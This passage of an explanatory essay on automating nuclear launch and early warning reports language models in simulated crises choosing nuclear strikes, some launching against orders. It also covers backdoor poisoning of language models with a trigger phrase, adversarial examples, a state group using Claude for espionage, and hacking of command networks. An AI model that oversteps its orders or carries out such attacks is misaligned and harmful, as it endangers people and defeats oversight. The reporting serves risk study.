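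Modern equipment can still lose communication without an attack. On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. Five underground control centres shared these missiles and took turns querying their status, and each centre could take over from the others. A loose circuit card made one centre send its queries out of turn, which interfered with the rest. The crews had to take centres off the network to restore contact, while security teams checked the missiles at their silos. The Air Force found no sign of an attack, and officials said the president could still have launched the missiles by other means.

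The Warren failure cut crews off from their missiles but not from their leaders, and no automatic system was set up to act on it. Still, it shows how a minor fault can disable several backups at once. Its length is also worrying because, in the best-known account of Perimeter, the waiting period applies only while the links to the General Staff still work. If those links are down, the system passes on launch authority at once, so repairs as slow as those at Warren would come too late.

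Perimeter requires signs of a nuclear explosion as well as lost contact with leaders, so an outage alone should not trigger it. But the two conditions are not independent, because a nuclear explosion can disrupt radio and damage electronics through a burst of electromagnetic energy. An accident with one of Russia's own warheads, or a limited strike far from Moscow, could therefore set off the sensors and cut the links to leaders who were alive and did not want to retaliate.

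### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning software finds its own patterns in examples, so testers have no full specification to check it against. Developers would have to simulate nuclear attacks because there are no real ones for the software to learn from. A simulation reflects its author's idea of how an enemy would strike, and the software may also learn accidental features of the simulator. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, and it did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. Software that learned from simulated attacks might be especially likely to mistake another simulation for a real attack, such as the one that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

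The software produces an answer even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A network that sorts objects into "missile" and "not a missile" must split its confidence between those two labels, and it can put nearly all of that confidence in the wrong label even when no one is trying to deceive it. A score of 99 per cent therefore does not mean that 99 out of 100 warnings with that score will be real.

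When a machine-learning system makes a mistake, engineers usually cannot trace it to a particular line of code. They can retrain the system on the case it got wrong, but retraining may change its answers to other cases and make earlier tests less informative. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough for nuclear operations without human control. The technology has improved greatly since then, but these systems still lack real attacks to learn from.

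Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or measures for judging proposals to put AI into nuclear command. They considered early warning a low-stakes use, at least for rule-based software that combines data, but the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 make that assessment hard to accept.

An incident in spring 2026 suggests how an AI error can spread through a military. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. American forces prepared to intercept the ship and came close to boarding it. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost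 led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources and says the analyst had misidentified the cargo, so the fault may have been as much the analyst's as the model's.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to the player who had made that choice.

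| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). The summary from Payne's university, King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. Payne's paper contains both figures, but the figure for use may be too high because it appears to count every choice at or above the level of tactical use, and some of the higher options were only threats.

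The games reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident escalated it to all-out war. One of GPT-5.2's orders was for tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the crisis had already escalated so far that a single accident was enough to override those limits.

GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, someone who tested the model only in games without a deadline would have judged it restrained, and that judgement could be wrong for a missile warning, which always comes with a deadline.

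The study is weaker evidence of how a model would advise a real president. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and no human players faced the same crises for comparison. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and the players avoided war. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players could also propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

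A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The length of Payne's games may explain part of the difference. If a player had a 1 in 50 chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, independently of the others, a game with 32 decisions would have about an even chance of including it.

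Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Developers can make a model repeat its answers by removing the randomness from its output, but a slight change in wording might still change its recommendation. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint. The study had no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question does not closely resemble a crisis.

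A change that most testers would consider harmless, such as switching the language of the prompt or of the model's reasoning, can reverse a model's recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that was already winning against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent, and when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Several other models recommended launching almost every time, regardless of language. Touchent had presented the task as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory, so these rates do not estimate what the models would advise in reality.

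*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. Developers have since released more capable models than any in these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. No one is known to be planning to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, so the results matter more for models that summarise intelligence or suggest options. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games can expose faults in such models but cannot by themselves show that the models are safe to use.

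### The case for AI as a check on warnings

AI could also catch some of the faults that cause false warnings. Besides removing false missile tracks, Agahi writes, it could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor data that suggest broken equipment. Unlike nuclear attacks, missile tests and sensor failures have happened many times, so developers have real examples to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer.

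Past false warnings suggest that these tools would help in some cases. In September 1983, software that followed each bright point over several minutes might have distinguished sunlit clouds from a climbing rocket. A detector of faulty equipment would probably have noticed the changing numbers of June 1980, though an ordinary error-checking code could have done so more simply. The detector might have found nothing wrong in November 1979, when the false data imitated a real attack, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 did fly like a submarine missile.

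A filter can also reject a real missile, and a state that feared this would set it to let doubtful tracks through. How the software's output is used matters as much as its accuracy. If officers can use it only to cast doubt on a warning, a fault it misses leaves them no worse informed than they would be without it. But a launcher that fires whenever the software finds nothing wrong would treat the same faulty warning as a confirmed attack.

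## How hacking could cause or provoke a launch

The false missile counts of June 1980 were easy to recognise because they were random. An intruder could send every command post the same plausible missile count, and could do so during a crisis, when officers already expected an attack.

### Causing a launch and preventing one

Andrew Futter, a British political scientist, distinguishes in *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) between attacks meant to cause a launch and attacks meant to prevent one. A state in a conflict with a nuclear power wants to prevent a launch, since the missiles would probably land on its own territory. A terrorist group might want to start a war between two other countries, but it is unlikely to have the means. Unal writes in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018) that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities".

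However, an attack meant to prevent a launch can provoke one. Leaders who discover an intruder in their nuclear command network may fear losing the ability to retaliate, and may fire while they still can. They cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, because both begin with the same break-in. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) adds that advanced militaries increasingly use the same sensors and data centres for nuclear warning and conventional war. A state trying to win a conventional battle might therefore unintentionally blind its enemy's nuclear warning system.

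Secrecy adds to the danger. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that cyber operations give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A state that has secretly disabled some of its enemy's missiles cannot say so, because the enemy would then repair them. Neither side backs down, because the enemy believes its missiles work and the attacker knows that some do not.

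Hackers could provoke a nuclear response without breaking into a nuclear system. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) recommends keeping nuclear weapons as the ultimate response to an "existential" cyberattack, one damaging enough that the government might lose control of the country. Leaders would have to identify the attacker correctly before retaliating.

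### What an intruder could attack

Schneider considers it difficult to simulate an attack by feeding false sensor data into a modern network. An intruder would need a separate way into each of many satellites and radars, and software that compares their reports could discard the false ones. The task is easier if only one kind of sensor watches a particular area, or if many sensors come from the same manufacturer. To fool an automated launcher, the false data only have to satisfy its rule, whereas officers deciding whether to launch may ask whether the attack makes sense, as Petrov did. An intruder who has stolen the software can practise on a copy until the deception works.

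Altering the warning messages may take fewer break-ins, because the sensors send their data to a small number of processing centres. Schneider argues that false data in a centre are more dangerous than a power cut or a wrecked computer, because the centre still appears to be working. In 1980, officers checked warning messages against the sensors, which a launcher that received only the centre's messages could not do.

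Discovering some false data can make people distrust all of it. In 2018 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, warned that commanders could face false warnings or lose trust in their ability to control their forces. Officers who no longer trust their screens might dismiss a real attack, or panic because they cannot tell what is happening. An automated launcher would not panic, but it would keep acting on false data unless its designers had given it a way to detect them.

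If missile crews need an order from the president to launch, an intruder who cuts the link prevents a launch. But in Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, a dead link after a nuclear explosion counts towards a launch, so the same intrusion would help cause one. It would also block any order to halt. The intruder would still have to fake the signs of an explosion or wait for a real one to start the process.

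Forged orders face the strongest defence because crews check each order against secret codes. An intruder who can only send messages could not cause a launch without valid codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s had found a back door into the radio network that carries launch orders to American submarines. The Navy then gave submarine crews new instructions for confirming an order. The investigation is not public, and it is unclear how an outsider would have obtained the codes, so Blair's account is stronger evidence that the network was weak than that a launch nearly happened.

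Codes protect an automated launcher less well. It has to store or generate valid codes, because it is meant for situations in which no leader may be alive to supply them. An intruder could therefore make it send genuine orders with valid codes by feeding it false data that met its launch conditions, without stealing or forging anything. Nothing in those orders would cause the missile crews or the missiles themselves to reject them.

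Tampering with components can go undetected for years. According to the Defense Science Board, Soviet intelligence began bugging electric typewriters at American diplomatic missions in Moscow and Leningrad in the late 1970s. Sixteen machines transmitted every keystroke, and the United States found out only through a tip from a foreign intelligence service. The board also reported that counterfeit parts were widespread in Pentagon systems.

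Schneider considers tampering with the chips inside the weapons both the hardest attack and the most dangerous, because a state that could disable many enemy weapons at once might risk striking first. Using a compromised chip to make the victim launch is harder than disabling its weapons as long as a crew has to act on the order, because the chip can't perform physical steps such as turning a key. In an automated launcher, the compromised chip could be in the component that decides whether to launch.

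Insiders already have the access that outside hackers must gain. Rules prevent any member of an American missile crew from launching alone, so a disloyal officer needs accomplices. Automation would remove the crew members who might misuse a weapon, but also the colleagues who could refuse to help them. It would give more power to programmers and technicians, because a change one of them made to the launch rule could take effect months later without anyone else's cooperation. A state could require several people to approve each change, but they would have to understand the software well enough to notice a hidden change.

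### Official findings on weapon security

American officials have worried since 1983 that hacking could lead to a nuclear launch. That year, President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into the computer that controls American missiles. According to Schneider, the film led Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of its vulnerability to hacking.

The best-known warning came 30 years later from the Defense Science Board, whose 24-member task force spent 18 months on the question and heard more than 50 briefings. The task force divided attackers into six tiers by skill and money. Attackers in the lowest two tiers use known flaws, those in the middle two can discover new ones, and those in the highest two can spend billions of dollars and several years to create flaws in well-protected systems. The task force placed only a few countries in the top group, including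 the United States, China and Russia.

The task force found that the Pentagon regularly tested its nuclear forces for reliability but had never assessed most of the systems from end to end against an attacker in the top group. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the land-based missile force. This gap in testing does not show that anyone could hack American nuclear weapons. The task force wanted Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, to be responsible for making sure those forces would still work under such an attack. That goal mainly concerns the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

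Small teams of Pentagon testers hacked other military systems during exercises, using tools that anyone could download. They caused so much disruption that the organisers usually had to restart the exercises without the hacking.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system. The last result is the most relevant to nuclear warning, because an intruder with similar access to a warning system could watch how officers react to false information and change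 that information in response.

Many operators did not notice the intrusions. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. In a third test, the intrusion detection software worked correctly, but it showed a red warning so often that the operators had stopped paying attention. Programme offices were also slow to fix vulnerabilities. In one case, they had corrected only one of the 20 found in an earlier test.

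GAO did not name the weapons, so its findings do not show that nuclear systems had the same faults. Nuclear command networks are probably better protected than the average weapon. But a real attack would be harder to withstand than the tests, most of which lasted a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours, whereas a hostile state could spend years.

GAO also warned that the Pentagon probably had a generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to hacking. Newer weapons often have to connect to those older ones, which puts them at risk too. Replacing the older weapons is slow, because major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, including the next land-based nuclear missile, a new class of nuclear-armed submarine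 and new missile-warning satellites. GAO now tracks whether programmes complete key cybersecurity assessments before they reach certain milestones, a sign that the Pentagon takes the problem more seriously than it did before 2014, when many programme offices tried to avoid such tests.

In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) point out that engineers first developed these systems when computers were in their infancy. According to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*, they were especially concerned that spoofing, in which an intruder makes false information appear to come from a trusted source, could "hijack" a launch decision. They also warn, in a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Report claims hackers could start a nuclear war through vulnerable weapons systems* (2018),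 that cyberattacks at times of high tension could escalate until a state used its nuclear weapons. They reasoned from possible routes of attack because there are no public data for calculating how often an intruder would succeed.

### Stuxnet and isolated networks

Malware can infect computers that have no internet connection, so isolating nuclear command systems, a commonly cited safeguard, may not keep hackers out. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. The computers that controlled the centrifuges were not connected to the internet, so the attackers probably brought the worm in on USB drives. Journalists later reported that an agent recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to bring in an early version.

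Once inside, Stuxnet copied itself from computer to computer until it found the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. It then changed the centrifuges' speed so that they wore out or broke, while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. The worm had also spread beyond Natanz to computers in many countries by the time a security company in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

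The use of recorded readings is the part of the Natanz hack most relevant to nuclear warning. The operators could have stopped the machines, but the readings on their screens gave them no reason to. A similar hack of an early-warning system could show officers an attack that was not happening or hide a real one.

Stuxnet sabotaged equipment over many months and did not need to work at a particular minute, whereas a faked missile attack would have to deceive several organisations within minutes. Stuxnet's creators also reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type as its targets, but hackers could not easily build a copy of another country's nuclear command network to practise on.

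Isolating a network does not guarantee its security. In 2008 someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military computer, and the infection compromised classified networks. GAO notes that radio and radar receivers can also give an intruder a way in. An early-warning system needs these receivers to work.

### Old equipment and the lack of a known case

The age of much nuclear equipment offers some protection. Until 2019, the American network that sends orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Few hackers know such machines, and many of the machines have no connection an outsider could reach. But their engineers did not design them to keep out modern hackers, and software this old may contain flaws that nobody has looked for. The United States is also replacing much of this equipment with digital systems, so the protection is temporary.

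No publicly known intrusion has produced a launch order. Intelligence services have had decades to try to enter one another's nuclear networks, and if spying could easily trigger a launch by accident, one might have happened by now. This record is weaker evidence about deliberate attempts, because the states with the necessary skill have not wanted to cause a launch. It also provides little evidence about automated launchers, because Perimeter is the only known example and is normally off. States keep their successful intrusions secret, as do many victims, so there may have been more close calls than the public knows about.

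Schneider adds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, particularly when they suspect hacking. Their caution is good evidence for keeping people in the launch decision, but it does not show that a system that launches without them would be safe.

### Deceiving a machine-learning system

Intruders can also attack machine-learning software by corrupting the examples it learns from or by crafting an input that it will misread.

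The first method is called data poisoning. An attacker adds a few false examples to the training data, all containing the same unusual detail. The software learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever that detail appears, and otherwise behaves normally. In 2017 Xinyun Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried this on face-recognition software. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make the software identify the wrong person more than 90 per cent of the time when the detail was present. In one version, the detail was a particular pair of glasses.

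Larger language models are not necessarily harder to poison. In 2025 researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment did not show that so few documents could cause a subtler fault.

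Ordinary tests will not reveal a poisoned model unless they happen to include the hidden signal. In an early-warning system, the signal could be a rare combination of readings that makes the software report a false attack or fail to report a real missile. Since most of the training examples would be simulated attacks, an insider able to alter the simulator could poison them.

The second method uses adversarial examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, took a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to see, and the classifier then labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

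They explained the effect with a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by a tiny amount *ε*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change raises the score. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the score rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*. If the image has 100,000 pixels and both *ε* and *m* are 0.01, the score rises by 10. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. Software can therefore pass every test with noisy data and still fail against carefully chosen changes.

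These attacks can also work on physical objects. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 85 per cent of the video frames they took from a moving car. Fooling a missile-warning satellite this way would be much harder, since the attacker would have to control what the sensor detects from thousands of kilometres away. An intruder already inside the network could change the data directly.

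An officer who looks at the original picture has a good chance of catching such a deception, because a change that fools the software may not fool a person. But automation bias makes the officer less likely to look before accepting the software's answer. Some sensor data also mean little to a person until software processes them. A launch system with no human check would act on the wrong answer immediately.

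### AI-assisted hacking and defence

AI can also help attackers break in. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) cites an Anthropic report from the same month with evidence that states and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for hacking, influence campaigns and military purposes. This evidence does not establish that the attempts succeeded, and none of it concerns a break-in to a nuclear command network.

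In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing passwords, while people made a few key decisions. The group succeeded in only a small number of cases, and the model's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work. Models have become much more capable since then. The Defense Science Board was reassured that only a few states, all with a great deal to lose, could carry out the most advanced attacks. If AI makes the necessary skills easier to acquire, more groups could carry out such attacks, including some that might want to cause a launch.

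Physical access will be harder to automate. An AI model can find a flaw in software it has a copy of, but someone still has to obtain the software and get the attack into a closed network.

Defenders can use the same technology. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws unknown to the organisers.

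It is difficult to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI that finds software flaws. A defender has the source code and can search it first, which is a large advantage for a closed military system. But weapons are slow to repair. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, although fully testing an update could take months. An attacker needs only one working flaw, and the defender's backlog of known flaws will grow if AI finds them faster than engineers can safely repair them.

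### A war game about hacked nuclear forces

Leaders also behave differently when they believe that they or their enemies are vulnerable to hacking. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied this with a war game that 580 people played in 115 teams. The sessions took place online and at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries, including the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts and 15 per cent as cyber experts.

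Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 types of action. They had no live opponent, and nobody told them how their plans turned out.

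The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit let a team break into its neighbour's nuclear command network, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability meant the neighbour could do the same to the team.

| Share of teams | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
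|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as many | – | – |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly six of these teams had only the exploit and three had both. With so few teams, the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance. The gap between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. If the exploit had made no difference, the probability that all nine launches came from the half of the teams that had one would be less than 1 in 500.

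The exploit seems to have made teams overconfident. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the danger from their neighbour's. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied at least partly on hacking, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players thought hacking was less likely to cause escalation because it was covert.

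The exploit in this game prevented the other side from launching, which encouraged its owners to attack because they thought they would be safe from retaliation. The game did not test an exploit that could make the enemy's weapons fire, and without a live opponent it could not show how a country would respond to finding its missiles disabled. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, and they say a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target had a highly centralised network with few backups.

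Fear of the neighbour's exploit did not lead teams to strike first. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted their own weapons would work.

That fear led many teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or to machines, Schneider and colleagues report. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", hoping that this would also deter the neighbour from using its exploit. The researchers do not say how many teams did this, so the game cannot show how common the temptation is.

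These plans are understandable, because an enemy cannot block an order that does not have to travel from the capital. But a launcher that acts without that order must rely on its own sensors and software, and an intruder who feeds them false data can cause a launch rather than just prevent one. One team also told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. Under that rule, a hacker who wanted only to disable the country's missiles could start a nuclear war, as could an equipment failure that the commanders mistook for hacking.

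## How the three failures combine: the arithmetic of false alarms

A mistaken launch usually takes more than one failure. A false warning has to appear, a second source has to agree with it, and everyone who could stop the launch has to let it go ahead. A simple model multiplies the three:

mistaken launches per year = false warnings per year × chance that a second source wrongly confirms one × chance that nobody stops the launch

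Suppose a state gets 2.5 false warnings a year, in line with NORAD's 1980 estimate of two or three computer and communications errors. Suppose also that a second source, such as a radar checking a satellite, wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of them. The state then sees 0.025 confirmed false warnings a year, or one every 40 years on average. If mistaken launches happen randomly at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rT*).

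| Chance that nobody stops a confirmed false warning | Average time between mistaken launches | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 440 years | 6.5% |
| 31% | 130 years | 21% |
| 100% | 40 years | 53% |

The 100 per cent row describes an automated launcher that reacts to missile warnings and stays on for all 30 years, with nobody able to stop it. Perimeter ignores missile warnings and is normally off, so its risk could be much lower, but nobody has published how often its explosion sensors give false readings.

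The 1 in 100 is an assumption. The 9 and 31 per cent come from the survey experiment on a fictional crisis with North Korea, where they were the shares of participants who ordered a strike without and with a consistently reliable AI adviser. Those participants were deciding whether to strike first, whereas officers would be responding to a warning that two sources had confirmed, which might be harder to resist. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing the two rates than for estimating either one. If over-trust affected real officers as much, mistaken launches would be about three and a half times as frequent.

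### Why most confirmed warnings would be false

Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and both sources always detect it. Over that time, the state in the example would see one real confirmed warning and 25 false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share that are false:

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.001) = 96 per cent

A confirmed attack is far from 99 per cent certain, even if the second source is wrong only 1 time in 100, because real attacks are so rare. The second source removes 99 per cent of the false warnings, but there were 2,500 of them for every real attack, so 25 remain. An officer who looks only at the second source's error rate could seriously overestimate the chance that the attack is real.

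A confirmed warning is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of a real attack during a tense month is 1 in 10, a confirmed warning in that month is about 98 per cent likely to be real. Officers therefore have good reason to take warnings more seriously when war seems close.

Crisis procedures can weaken the confirmation of an attack warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already points to an attack, so one faulty sensor can be enough to produce such a report. Blair also reported that NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, because it feared sabotage.

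If every false warning counts as confirmed during that tense month, about two-thirds of confirmed warnings are false, even with a 1 in 10 chance of a real attack. If leaders switched on an automated launcher for just that month and it followed the same rule, it would have a 19 per cent chance of firing by mistake.

### How much each input matters

The table below starts from the 31 per cent case and changes one input at a time.

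| Change | Chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years | Share of confirmed warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 96% |
| False warnings, or the chance of false confirmation, fall to a tenth | 2.3% | 71% |
| False warnings, or the chance of false confirmation, rise tenfold | 90% | 99.6% |
| People fail to stop 3.1% instead of 31% | 2.3% | 96% |
| Real attacks come once in 100 years | 21% | 71% |
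| Real attacks come once in 10,000 years | 21% | 99.6% |

Several moderate problems can combine into a large one because the inputs multiply. In the 9 per cent case, the 30-year risk is 6.5 per cent. If only one input changes, the risk rises to 13 per cent when the number of false warnings doubles, to 29 per cent when the chance of false confirmation rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and to 21 per cent when over-trust rises from 9 per cent to the experiment's 31 per cent. If all three change, it rises to 90 per cent.

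Soviet designers set a far stricter standard. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the chance of an extinction-level impact at around 1 in 100 million a year. An automated launcher that received 2.5 false warnings a year would be that safe only if its second source wrongly confirmed no more than one in 250 million of them, a rate too low for any test to establish.

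### What over-trust, malfunction and hacking change

Malfunctions increase the number of false warnings. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI will reduce that number by making early warning more accurate. But people check a reliable machine less, so some of the benefit may be lost. If better software cut false warnings to a tenth, the 30-year risk in the 9 per cent case would fall from 6.5 to 0.7 per cent. If officers also came to trust the software as much as the participants trusted the reliable adviser, the risk would fall only to 2.3 per cent.

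Over-trust makes it less likely that anyone will stop a launch. It also raises the chance of false confirmation if the second source is an officer who only repeats the computer's answer.

Hacking can push the chance of false confirmation towards 100 per cent, because an intruder who controls both sources can make them agree. If this happened once in 30 years, on top of the ordinary false warnings, the risk over that period would rise from 6.5 to 15 per cent in the 9 per cent case and from 21 to 45 per cent in the 31 per cent case, while an automated launcher would be certain to fire.

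An intruder can also choose when to attack, so an average yearly rate describes hacking poorly. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, list intelligent adversaries who adapt as one reason standard risk methods are hard to apply to nuclear war.

### Common-cause failure

Designers can multiply the error rates of two safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently, which is not so in a common-cause failure. If *s* is the share of false warnings whose cause affects both sources, and *q* is the chance that the sources wrongly agree for unrelated reasons, then:

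chance of false confirmation = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

If *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is 1 in 100, the chance of false confirmation is about 1.01 in 100, and shared causes account for 99 per cent of it. Making unrelated errors ten times rarer would lower the total by less than 1 per cent, so engineers would do better to look for whatever the two sources have in common, such as a computer, a power supply or a software supplier.

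Training data have repeatedly been a shared cause of false alarms, as in the American one of November 1979. Podvig describes a Soviet case from January 1978, when a senior Communist Party official was visiting a warning radar in the Far East. The unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode as a demonstration, without telling headquarters. Every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, received an alarm about a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the reported missiles were due to land.

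A phone call to another command post may not provide an independent check either. In a Russian Nuclear Forces Project article on the June 1980 alerts, Podvig imagines the false numbers replaced by an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

People can also fail for the same reason, as Skitka's pairs of students did when they relied on the same aid. Two officers who each miss 31 per cent of confirmed false warnings would together let through only about 10 per cent if they judged independently, but might still let through 31 per cent if they trusted the same screen.

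### Published estimates

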